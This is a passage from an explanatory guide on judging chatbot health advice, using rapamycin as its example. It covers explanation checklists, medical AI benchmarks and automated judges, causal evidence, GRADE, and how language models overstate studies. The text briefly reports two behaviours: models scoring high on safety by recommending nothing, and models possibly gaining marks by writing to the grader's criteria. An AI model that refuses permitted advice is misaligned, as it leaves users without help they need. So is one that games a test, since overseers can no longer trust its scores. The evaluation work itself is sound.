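The distinction is less clear for language models. Fuellen and colleagues count a user's ability to ask the system for an explanation as an aspect of intrinsic explainability. But the reply is generated text and, unlike the weights, is not the calculation itself, so someone still has to test it from outside.

### Ten things to look for

Some of the eight requirements are hard to apply to a paragraph on a screen. For example, the man can't tell from a summary whether the system followed a standard procedure. An explanation either contains each of the ten items below or doesn't.

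Several of them also appear among the 73 general criteria that guided physicians in writing *ClinConsensus*, a medical test for AI models (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). One criterion is that the system should distinguish between facts, guideline recommendations, expert consensus, research evidence and its own inferences. Another is that it should state when advice on self-care stops applying.

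The table marks both rapamycin summaries, the favourable one that promises modest fat loss and the more guarded one.

| The explanation should state | Favourable summary | Guarded summary |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action, dose and duration | 5 mg a week, no duration | 5 mg a week, but also an "individually determined" dose; no duration |
| Whom the advice is for, and who should not follow it | A 50-year-old overweight man, no exclusions | The same, plus his slow vaccine response; no exclusions |
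| What the comparison is | Missing | Missing |
| The expected effect, its size and its time span | Three benefits, no time span, and no size beyond "modest" fat loss | "Some" longevity and immune benefits, no size or time span |
| How certain each claim is | General hedges | General hedges, plus a call for more human research |
| The harms | "Relatively benign", with no example | "Manageable", with no example |
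| The mechanism, and whether studies have shown it in people at this dose | mTOR and autophagy, status missing | Missing |
| Which facts about the patient affected the advice, and how | Age, weight and IGF-1, but not the vaccine response | All four facts, but not what difference each made |
| What the system looked for and did not find | Missing | Long-term risks unknown, but no account of the search |
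| What would change the advice | Blood tests to monitor, but no result that should make him stop | The same |

Neither summary fully meets any of the ten. Fuellen and colleagues put the full answers in a supplement, and these may do better, but many readers would act on the summary.

The promised benefits are difficult to interpret without a stated comparison. Better immune function could mean better than on a dummy pill, on the man's own last test or in other men of 50. He also can't check whether the side effects are "relatively benign" or "manageable" without knowing what they are. The guarded summary is inconsistent too, because it describes the risks as manageable and the long-term risks as unknown.

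A usable statement about fat loss would give the number of people in a trial, their ages, the dose, the length of the trial and how many more kilograms they lost than people on a placebo. If the system can't supply those details, it should state that it found no such trial. Otherwise, readers may assume that somebody has studied the question.

The last item also lets a tester check the explanation. If an explanation states that kidney disease would reverse the advice, the tester can add kidney disease to the question and see whether the advice reverses.

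Adding up the marks is a problem because the items are not equally important. An explanation that omits a serious harm should fail even if it gives a precise dose and meets every other item.

### Seven models on longevity advice

*Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025) turned part of Fuellen's list into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a method for marking the answers. Fuellen was also on this team.

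Jarchow drafted 25 profiles of invented people, with blood results and other measurements. Nineteen ask about eating less, fasting or exercise, and six ask about supplements or drugs, including two who ask about rapamycin. Each profile came with a yes-or-no verdict and notes on what a good answer should contain. Four physicians reviewed the profiles, verdicts and notes in three rounds. Nine of the profiles contain a trap. Five of these include signs of a possible hormonal disorder that should be addressed before any longevity treatment, and the other four describe older people whose illnesses rule out the intervention.

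The researchers then made eight versions of each of the 25 profiles by varying whether the background was short or long, whether the profile was a paragraph or a list, and whether it ended with a distracting statement. They combined each version with five sets of instructions to the model, which made 25 × 8 × 5 = 1,000 test cases. Seven models answered every case four times with retrieval and four times without, giving 56,000 responses.

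Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The other four were open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 14B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Llama3 Med42 8B, which had extra medical training. GPT-4o mini was also the automated judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. It received the test case, the response and the physician-approved notes, and passed or failed each response on five criteria. The criteria did not include causality, on which the rapamycin answers had done less well.

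The paper reports the results as balanced accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Explainability | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Safety | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

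GPT-4o was the strongest model overall, but it scored much higher for explainability (0.94) than for correctness (0.73). If we read the scores as shares of responses, at least 21 per cent of its responses passed for explainability but failed for correctness, so a patient who trusted the clearest explanations would often have followed bad advice.

The high safety scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can score well by recommending nothing. Jarchow and colleagues point out that refusing to recommend even diet or exercise may not be in the user's interest.

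Retrieval drew on about 18,000 papers on ageing and longevity. It helped Qwen but made GPT-4o's responses worse on every criterion except correctness. Jarchow and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages may have diluted the useful information. They tried only one retrieval method, so the result isn't evidence against retrieval in general.

More specific instructions helped the middling models most, raising their scores by 0.02 to 0.18. GPT-4o improved only slightly. Naming the five criteria worked as well overall as also defining them. Anyone using a weaker model can therefore get a fuller answer by including the checklist in the question. But these instructions listed the same criteria that the judge used, so the models may have gained partly by writing to the marking scheme.

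All the models did best on people over 60. Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 0.78 for them and 0.63 for people aged 40 to 60, the group that includes the man in the rapamycin example. This is probably because the older profiles featured common illnesses such as osteoporosis and heart disease, while the younger ones featured rarer hormonal disorders.

Jarchow and colleagues tested the main models in February and March 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the tested models' scores aren't a sound basis for judging a current chatbot. The profiles also contained more information than most users supply, and the models couldn't ask questions.

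### How rubric scoring works

Most recent medical benchmarks use a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a response can meet or miss. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Zheng and colleagues report that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

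Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a good response should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. An automated judge decides whether the response meets each one. The score is

score = (points for all the criteria met) / (total of the positive points).

Suppose a rubric for the rapamycin question gives 8 points for stating that the long-term risks are unknown, 7 for naming the main side effects and 5 for giving the dose. It deducts 6 for claiming that the drug is proven to lengthen human life. A response that gives the dose and states that the long-term risks are unknown scores 13/20, or 65 per cent. A response that meets all three positive criteria but also makes the false claim scores 14/20, or 70 per cent. The response with the false claim scores higher because points for one part can offset a fault in another.

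Zheng and colleagues tried to limit this in their Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a response gets no credit until it meets ten. If *s* is the number of criteria met, the credit for a case is

max(0, *s* − 9) / 21.

They chose ten because physicians who answered a sample of the cases met 10.19 criteria on average, which means they explicitly covered only about a third of what other physicians thought a response should contain. Rubrics tend to give thorough writers higher scores, and a short reply can be good without spelling everything out, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of their advice was missing or wrong.

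GPT-5.2 did best of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested. It met 52.1 per cent of the criteria but earned only 32.9 per cent of the credit. The low scores are partly due to the researchers removing cases on which earlier models did well.

The models met 60.2 per cent of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and appropriate disclaimers, but only 38.8 per cent of those specific to the patient's case. Both rapamycin summaries fit this pattern. They advise the man to see a physician, which would suit almost anyone, but omit details that he in particular would need.

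### Scores in 2026

A model's score depends heavily on the rubric, so a high percentage means little until one has read the criteria. GPT-4o, which got 0.94 for explainability from Jarchow's judge, scored 32.0 per cent on HealthBench in results published by OpenAI. It scored 0.0 per cent on a harder selection of the same conversations and 88.7 per cent on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

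HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a November comparison of 22 models, dropped HealthBench because eight models scored too similarly in a trial. *InclusionMed* instead used HealthBench Professional, a successor with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions.

OpenAI launched this successor in April 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reported that physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also built the test on which its product scored highest.

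Newer models do better. The collaboration gives HealthBench Professional results by category, without a single total:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 62.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
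| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

When the collaboration sorted the same cases by type of clinical work, GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was 61.4, so its total must be higher than 59.0, the highest score in April.

All ten leading models did better at patient communication than at clinical decision-making, though the comparison is rough because at most 32 cases tested patient communication. The models communicate well partly because they write well, and good writing also makes bad advice more convincing. All ten also scored lower on planning treatment than on assessment and diagnosis, which matters because a health recommendation is a small treatment plan.

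None of these scores covers the man's situation directly. *InclusionMed* includes no benchmark designed mainly for patients and the public, because the collaboration found none that passed its checks. The questions in HealthBench Professional came from clinicians, who know which facts to supply. Even so, seven of the ten leading models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, which a patient with an incomplete question depends on most.

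### Checking the automated judge

Automated judges make these benchmarks practical. Jarchow's study needed 280,000 verdicts, far more than a few physicians could produce. But the scores are only as reliable as the judge, so researchers compare its verdicts with people's.

Jarchow and colleagues did this with 1,000 verdicts and reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

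κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater passes 90 per cent of responses, they would agree by chance 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Actual agreement of 93 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.61.

Across the five criteria, kappa ranged from 0.63 for safety to 0.81 for correctness. The low figure for safety may partly reflect how many responses passed, as in the example. These are good results, but the only human rater, Jarchow, had also drafted the test items and the notes that guided the judge. A physician who had seen neither might have agreed with the judge less often.

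Physicians disagree with one another too. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions using macro-F1, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model's responses they were marking. An automated judge based on GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 against the two groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI also found its GPT-4.1 judge for HealthBench agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

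A judge can match this level of agreement and still be stricter than physicians. The GPT-5.1 judge marked 36.9 per cent of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 per cent. On the full benchmark, four of the top five models stayed in the top five after a switch to a more lenient judge trained on physicians' verdicts. Rankings are therefore more dependable than scores, and percentages from different judges are not comparable.

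Anyone using an automated judge should give it expert notes for each case and choose a model that isn't being tested. At least two clinicians who didn't write the questions should mark a sample independently. The results should show each criterion separately, and a response with a serious fault, such as a missing contraindication, should fail outright.

Using human raters doesn't solve every problem. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a Google system that searches for evidence and cites it with the plain Gemini model underneath. Seventeen users judged the answers to 50 personal health questions. They marked 96.9 per cent of the system's answers as trustworthy, against 38.7 per cent for the plain model, but rated the two about equally for relevance and for use of the person's data. In a separate test of more than 2,000 exam questions, the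 system was right 83.6 per cent of the time and the plain model 81.8 per cent. The two tests measure different things, and the citations may justify some of the extra trust, but trust was 58 percentage points higher and accuracy only about two.

### Why a high score says nothing about faithfulness

An automated judge receives the question, the response and perhaps some expert notes. It has no access to the calculation that produced the response, so two systems that write the same words get the same score, even if they arrived at the advice in different ways.

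For the woman with low ferritin, a judge would give full marks to an explanation that cites her blood test, even if the chatbot had really based its recommendation on her friend's enthusiasm. GPT-4o's 0.94 for explainability therefore means that GPT-4o mini usually rated its explanations as clear. The score doesn't show whether they were faithful. Giving the judge the reasoning trace wouldn't establish that either, because a trace can also be unfaithful.

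A benchmark can provide indirect evidence of which facts a model relies on if its cases vary in those facts. A model that ignored blood results would probably miss many of the hormonal disorders in Jarchow and colleagues' cases and lose marks for correctness. Adding distracting statements came closer to a direct test because it changed one thing and left the rest of the case the same. Most models' scores barely changed, although Llama 3.2 3B's did. But the statements were designed to be irrelevant, so this shows only that most models could ignore irrelevant information. Jarchow and colleagues did not change the age within a profile, which would have shown whether a model that gives a person's age as a reason actually depends on it.

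## Checking that the intervention causes the benefit

An explanation can contain every item on a checklist and still be wrong about the intervention's benefit. To check whether the intervention works, a reader has to state the promised benefit precisely, find the studies behind it and judge whether they apply to the person who asked.

### Writing the claim as a comparison

The first step is to rewrite a vague promise such as "improved immune function" as a comparison between the same person with and without the intervention, on a named outcome over a stated time. For the man asking about rapamycin, the claim might be that he will catch fewer respiratory infections over the next year if he takes 5 mg a week than if he doesn't. It might instead be that he will make more antibodies after his next flu vaccination if he takes it. A study could support the second claim without supporting the first.

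The comparison also needs a size, and explanations often give it in the form that sounds largest. Suppose a chatbot recommends a tablet because it reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25 per cent. This is a relative reduction, so what it is worth depends on the person's risk without the tablet. If that risk is 8 per cent over ten years, the absolute reduction is

8% × 0.25 = 2 percentage points,

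and the risk falls to 6 per cent. Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number of people who must take the tablet for one of them to benefit, which is 1/0.02 = 50. An explanation could present these facts in any of four ways:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Relative reduction | The tablet cuts your risk of a heart attack by a quarter |
| Absolute reduction | The tablet lowers your ten-year risk from 8 per cent to 6 per cent |
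| Number needed to treat | Fifty people like you must take the tablet for ten years to prevent one heart attack |
| Counts | Of 100 people who take it for ten years, 2 avoid a heart attack, 6 have one anyway and 92 would not have had one |

For someone whose ten-year risk is only 1 per cent, the same 25 per cent reduction lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so 400 people must take the tablet for one to benefit. The risk of side effects doesn't shrink in the same way. If the tablet seriously harms 1 person in 100, then among 400 people at 8 per cent risk it prevents eight heart attacks and harms four people. Among 400 people at 1 per cent risk, it prevents one heart attack and still harms four people. Healthy people who want to live longer are mostly closer to the lower risk, so they can learn very little from a relative figure alone. Readers should also watch for explanations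 that give the benefit in relative form and the harm in absolute form, which makes the tablet look better than it is.

### Other reasons why users might do better

Once the claim is precise, the reader can look for the kind of study that produced it. In *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, Maziarz (2023) argues that the main kinds of medical research support different causal claims. Laboratory work can show a mechanism by which one thing contributes to another. Observational studies can show that people with some characteristic have a different risk, given the other causes that researchers took into account. Randomised trials can show that changing one thing changes another. An observational finding may be enough to predict who will fall ill, but advice to take something is a claim about what a change will do, so it normally needs a trial.

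The main reason is confounding, in which some other factor affects both who takes the intervention and how they fare. Suppose a supplement does nothing at all. Exercise does help, and over ten years 5 per cent of people who exercise have a heart attack, against 10 per cent of people who don't. Supplement users tend to exercise:

| | Exercise | Don't exercise | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
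| 1,000 supplement users | 800 | 200 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 6% |
| 1,000 non-users | 400 | 600 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 8% |

The users' risk is 25 per cent lower, exactly as it was with the tablet that worked. In general,

difference between users and non-users = effect on the users + difference that would have existed anyway.

Here the effect is zero and the second term is 2 percentage points. If researchers had recorded exercise, they could compare people who exercised the same amount, and the difference would vanish. They can't do this for factors they didn't measure or measured badly.

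The habits of people who look after themselves are especially hard to measure, and epidemiologists call the resulting error healthy-user bias. The Coronary Drug Project, a 1970s trial in men who had survived a heart attack, showed how large this bias can be. Among men given placebo capsules, about 15 per cent of those who took at least four fifths of them died within five years, compared with 28 per cent of those who took fewer. Adjusting for 40 characteristics only narrowed the gap to about 16 versus 26 per cent.

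Studies of people who already take rapamycin have a similar problem. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) discusses a survey that compared 333 users with 172 non-users. People who had serious side effects had probably stopped taking the drug and so were not surveyed as users. The users also knew what they were taking, which could have affected how they said they felt. Even so, most users did not report feeling younger or more energetic.

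### Vitamin D in observational studies and in a large trial

Research on vitamin D shows how much results from the two kinds of study can differ. In 2012, Wang and colleagues combined 19 observational studies, covering about 66,000 participants, and found that people with the lowest blood levels of vitamin D had a 52 per cent higher risk of cardiovascular disease than people with the highest. A chatbot could use this finding to argue convincingly for taking supplements.

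In the VITAL trial, Manson and colleagues randomly assigned 25,871 older American adults to 2,000 units of vitamin D a day or a placebo and followed them for a median of 5.3 years. They published the main results in 2019:

| Outcome | Vitamin D (12,927 people) | Placebo (12,944 people) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 396 | 409 | 0.97 (0.85 to 1.12) |
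| Invasive cancer | 793 | 824 | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.06) |

A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference in the rate of events, and the confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Vitamin D supplements made little or no difference to either outcome. The observational result probably reflected other differences between the groups. People who are active outdoors get more sun, which raises vitamin D, while people who are obese or ill tend to have low levels.

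Most VITAL participants already had adequate vitamin D levels, so the trial can't rule out a benefit for people with a serious deficiency. Cancer deaths were somewhat lower with vitamin D (hazard ratio 0.83), though the confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.02 includes no effect. But if a chatbot tells a man with normal vitamin D that supplements will protect his heart, it is relying on an association that did not hold up when researchers tested it.

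### Surrogate outcomes and different patients

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing. Many trials use a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as a blood marker that stands in for an outcome the patient cares about. Surrogates respond sooner than illnesses do, so the trials are shorter and cheaper. But surrogates can mislead badly, as they did when drugs given after a heart attack suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. If an explanation's claim of better health is based on a surrogate, the reader should look for trials in which improving that surrogate also improved health.

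A reader should compare the study participants' age, sex, illnesses and dose with those of the person asking, and check whom the researchers excluded. A difference matters only if there is reason to think it would change the benefit or the harm. For example, kidney disease matters if the kidneys clear the drug.

### Rating the evidence with GRADE

Guideline panels need a consistent way to combine these judgements, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group has developed since 2000. A panel rates the whole body of evidence for one outcome at a time, so a drug may have strong evidence for one effect and weak evidence for another. There are four levels of certainty:

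- High: the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. The panel then looks for five problems, each of which can lower the rating by one level or more.

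| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Many participants dropped out, and the researchers analysed only those who stayed |
| Inconsistency | Two similar trials reached opposite results and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The trial tested older people, a related drug or a surrogate outcome |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes both a useful benefit and a harm |
| Publication bias | Researchers probably left disappointing trials unpublished |

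Three things can raise the rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a very large effect, usually at least a doubling or halving of risk. The second is a clear dose-response pattern. The third is likely confounding that would have hidden some of the effect, so that the real effect is probably larger. The standard example of a causal claim that needed no randomised trial is that smoking causes lung cancer, because smokers' risk was many times higher and rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked.

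GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately, as strong or conditional (also called weak). Strength depends on certainty, the balance of benefit and harm, what patients value, and cost. A panel could have high certainty that the tablet in the example prevents one heart attack per 50 people and still make only a conditional recommendation, because many people wouldn't take a tablet every day for ten years for that chance of benefit. A panel can also recommend strongly against a treatment with uncertain benefits if it is confident about serious harm. Readers therefore can't tell how good the evidence is from "I strongly recommend" in a chatbot's answer, and the explanation should state certainty and strength separately.

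### Does weekly rapamycin reduce fat?

The favourable rapamycin summary includes a promise of "modest fat loss". The closest test of this is PEARL, a trial run by AgelessRx, an online clinic that offers rapamycin. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 114 people aged 50 to 85 who completed the trial. They took either a placebo or 5 mg or 10 mg of rapamycin once a week for 48 weeks. The researchers had chosen visceral fat, the fat around the organs, as the primary outcome, meaning the main test set in advance. It did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.94).

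This doesn't rule out an effect of rapamycin on fat. After 48 weeks, the change in visceral fat among men on 5 mg was 14 percentage points more favourable than among men on placebo, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 points better to 17 points worse. The trial was too small to detect a modest change. Moel and colleagues add that their participants were health-conscious and may have had little fat to lose, which might not be true of a moderately overweight man.

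The capsules in PEARL also came from a compounding pharmacy, which makes its own preparations. Partway through the trial, the researchers learned that the capsules produced only about a third of the blood concentration of commercial tablets for the same dose. So 5 mg in PEARL was equivalent to less than 2 mg of the standard drug. If the man took 5 mg in commercial tablets, he would get more than even the 10 mg group did. Neither summary mentions the formulation.

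Other studies offer a little support for fat loss. *What is the clinical evidence to support off-label rapamycin therapy* (Hands, Lustgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week trial of 1 mg a day in 25 people aged 70 to 95. The rapamycin group lost weight, but people of that age may be losing muscle rather than fat. In *Metabolic consequences of long-term rapamycin exposure on common marmoset monkeys (Callithrix jacchus)*, treated marmosets had less fat in months two, three and five, but the difference then disappeared. The early measurements alone would give the wrong impression of a drug that people take for years.

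PEARL also shows why changes in the treated group need to be compared with changes in the placebo group. Its abstract reports that emotional well-being improved for people on 5 mg. Their score rose by 5.2 points, but the placebo group's rose by 4.3, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without the drug. The same applies to possible harms. Hands and colleagues list higher triglycerides and a higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, among the differences between groups in the trial of 1 mg a day. According to Lamming, those changes were significant only within the rapamycin group (*p* = 0.05 and 0.03), and the differences from placebo were not significant (*p* = 0.12 and 0.07).

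Claude 3 Opus answered a year before PEARL came out, so its answer could not have included the result. But the answer promised fat loss when no long randomised trial had tested for it. The guarded summary is closer to what the trial later found.

### Does it improve immunity?

The immune claim has better evidence, but much of it concerns other drugs and older people. In a 2014 trial of 218 healthy older adults, Mannick and colleagues tested everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin. Participants took it for six weeks, stopped for two weeks and then had a flu vaccination. Hands and colleagues report that low doses, including 5 mg a week, increased antibody levels by about 20 per cent.

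This result may not apply to a man with a slow response to vaccination, although the weekly dose matches his. He would be taking a different drug, he is at least 15 years younger than the participants, and they weren't taking everolimus when they had the vaccine. Antibody level is also a surrogate for the outcome he presumably wants, which is to be ill less often.

Later trials tested RTB101, another drug that inhibits mTOR. In a mid-sized trial, 10 mg once a day reduced respiratory infections, but the other regimens, including the same dose with everolimus, did not. A phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before approval, then enrolled 1,024 older adults. *Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?* reports that 26 per cent of people on RTB101 had a respiratory illness with symptoms, compared with 25 per cent on placebo. Genes that help cells fight viruses became more active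 in both trials, so in the larger trial the drug had its intended biological effect without reducing illness.

The researchers had reasons to think the phase 3 result was too pessimistic. At the FDA's request they had switched from counting laboratory-confirmed infections to counting symptoms that patients reported, and they had excluded smokers and people with chronic lung disease. These are fair points, but they explain a negative result after the fact. Slides from the trial leader on the American Geriatrics Society website show that the reduction in infections was mainly in the oldest participants, which does not help show that a man of 50 would benefit. *What Do We Know About Immune System Aging*, a 2026 review, views the infection results more favourably, but notes that no trial of these drugs has yet shown an improvement in outcomes such as mortality.

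Some evidence suggests instead that rapamycin increases the risk of infection. Doctors use it to suppress the immune system after organ transplants, usually at higher and more frequent doses. Lamming describes a New York doctor with about 1,500 patients on weekly rapamycin who believed it roughly doubled their risk of bacterial infections, but this was an impression without a control group. PEARL found similar numbers of colds and flu-like illnesses in all its groups, though at lower effective doses.

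The trial nearest to the man's dose is a small one from New Zealand. Stanfield, Leroux and colleagues (2026), in *Exercise and Weekly Sirolimus (Rapamycin) in Older Adults*, gave 40 inactive people aged 65 to 85 an exercise programme, with either 6 mg of rapamycin a week in commercial tablets or a placebo. They hoped that the drug would increase the benefits of exercise. After 13 weeks, the rapamycin group did about two fewer chair stands in 30 seconds than the placebo group, although this main result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). The same number of people in each group had side effects, but the rapamycin group had 99 adverse events, compared with 63 in the placebo group, including a case of pneumonia that the drug may have caused. It is hard to defend calling the drug "relatively benign" without mentioning figures like these.

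A GRADE panel would probably rate the evidence for both benefits as low or very low certainty for this man. The main problems are imprecision and PEARL's weaker capsules for fat loss, and conflicting trials, different drugs and the participants' age for infections. A justified version of the two claims would be roughly: "Weekly rapamycin did not measurably reduce visceral fat in the only year-long trial. Related drugs improved older people's response to flu vaccine, but the largest trial did not find that people fell ill less often. Nobody has shown either benefit in healthy men of 50."

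### Why a predictor is not a treatment effect

Some health recommendations come from models that predict illness or death, and their explanations list the features that most affected the prediction. Such a list shouldn't be read as advice on what to change. The pneumonia model, for example, rated asthma as protective.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s found the asthma rule in a second system, which produced readable rules. They suspected that their more accurate neural network had learned the same thing and decided the network was too risky to use on patients. For the 2015 paper, Caruana's team trained a model that graphs each feature's contribution, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

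The graph explained the model faithfully, because the model did subtract risk for asthma. But the benefit came from the extra care, so it would be false to claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that readable models encourage this kind of causal misreading.

In the notation of causal inference, a predictive model estimates

P(*Y* | *X* = *x*),

the probability of outcome *Y* among people who happen to have the value *x*. A recommendation depends on

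P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)),

the probability if someone sets *X* to *x*. The two are equal in a randomised trial, where chance determines *X*. In ordinary records they can differ greatly, or even point in opposite directions. Techniques such as Shapley values describe the first quantity more clearly but don't turn it into the second.

Ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from blood or DNA measurements, have a similar problem. *In-silico Evaluation of Aging-Related Interventions Using Omics Data and Predictive Modeling* explains that developers train almost all of them on observational data, in which time passes but no intervention is tested. A clock may therefore learn which markers accompany old age without learning what happens when a drug changes them.

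Hands and colleagues, for example, entered average results from the trial of 1 mg a day into a clock called PhenoAge. The rapamycin group's estimated age fell from 81.3 to 77.4, while the placebo group's rose from 78.3 to 78.5. A chatbot could easily overstate this result by reporting that rapamycin takes four years off your age. Part of the fall may be chance variation evening out, because the rapamycin group's estimated age was three years higher than the placebo group's at the start and only about one year lower at the end. Two of the inputs were also assumed values, because the trial had not reported them. Hands and colleagues call the analysis suggestive at best. Even a solid result would only show a change in a surrogate outcome.

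### Do language models overstate studies?

Readers who can't get through the trials themselves may ask a chatbot to summarise them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, checking for three ways a summary can broaden a result. It can drop the numbers and describe a whole category of people, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into advice. For example, "Eight women who took 10 mg gained lean mass" might become "rapamycin increases lean mass in women", and then "older women should consider rapamycin".

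The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, contained at least one such broad conclusion:

| Source | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the output less random, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, but users usually can't change this setting in an ordinary chat window. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in experts' summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

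Peters and Chin-Yee counted any conclusion broader than the source, even if other evidence supported it, so some of these statements may have been true. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, and the models have since changed, but newer work is consistent with their findings. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failing of all three. Retrieval from a database of medical research improved the faithfulness score by only 0.013. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. The paper suggests that models may overuse broad statements because they overrate their credibility, and that they may not account for unpublished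 negative results.

People overstate studies too. In PEARL, lean mass improved only among the eight women on 10 mg. *Which Approach to Choose to Counteract Musculoskeletal Aging?*, a review of exercise and ageing, attributes the improvement to the whole 10 mg group, most of whom were men. Lamming writes that people on rapamycin in the New Zealand trial could do significantly fewer chair stands, but the difference was significant only in two secondary analyses, not in the main one. A model that relies on reviews will repeat such errors even if it summarises the reviews perfectly. For a claim that matters, the reader should check the trial report for the primary outcome, the number of people in the relevant group and the comparison with placebo.

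### Can a model grade the evidence?

A more ambitious use is to have a model judge the quality of the studies. Most tests of this compare the model's ratings with those of human reviewers on one aspect of quality, usually the risk of bias or the completeness of a study's report.

Some results are encouraging. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 came close to human ratings on four standard appraisal tools, especially those with clearly defined criteria. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed substantially with people on overall scores. They identified a study's design well but were less accurate on sampling and data analysis, where a reader is more likely to need help. Gemini also rated the weaker studies too highly.

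Other models are too strict. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports that models were less accurate than human reviewers and often judged real studies against an ideal study that nobody could carry out. The models did worst on the studies with the most serious flaws. The paper cites similar conclusions from a test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) also found GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro stricter than junior reviewers at checking how fully observational studies reported their methods. Senior experts were also strict, so strictness is not always a fault.

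These models are already behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. For now, the evidence supports using a model as a second reviewer that points out problems a person may have missed. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* gives a reason to ask for more than a rating, because a model can agree with human reviewers about a trial's risk of bias while making claims that nobody can trace to the trial report. It is useful to ask the model to rate each of the five GRADE problems separately and quote the passage behind each rating, so that the reader can look it up.

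## Testing a biological mechanism link by link

The favourable rapamycin summary promises longevity benefits "via periodic mTOR inhibition and autophagy". That phrase describes a mechanism, the chain of biological steps by which an intervention is supposed to produce its effect. A reader has to check each link in the chain to find out how much the mechanism adds to the case for taking rapamycin.

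### Evidence for a mechanism and evidence from one

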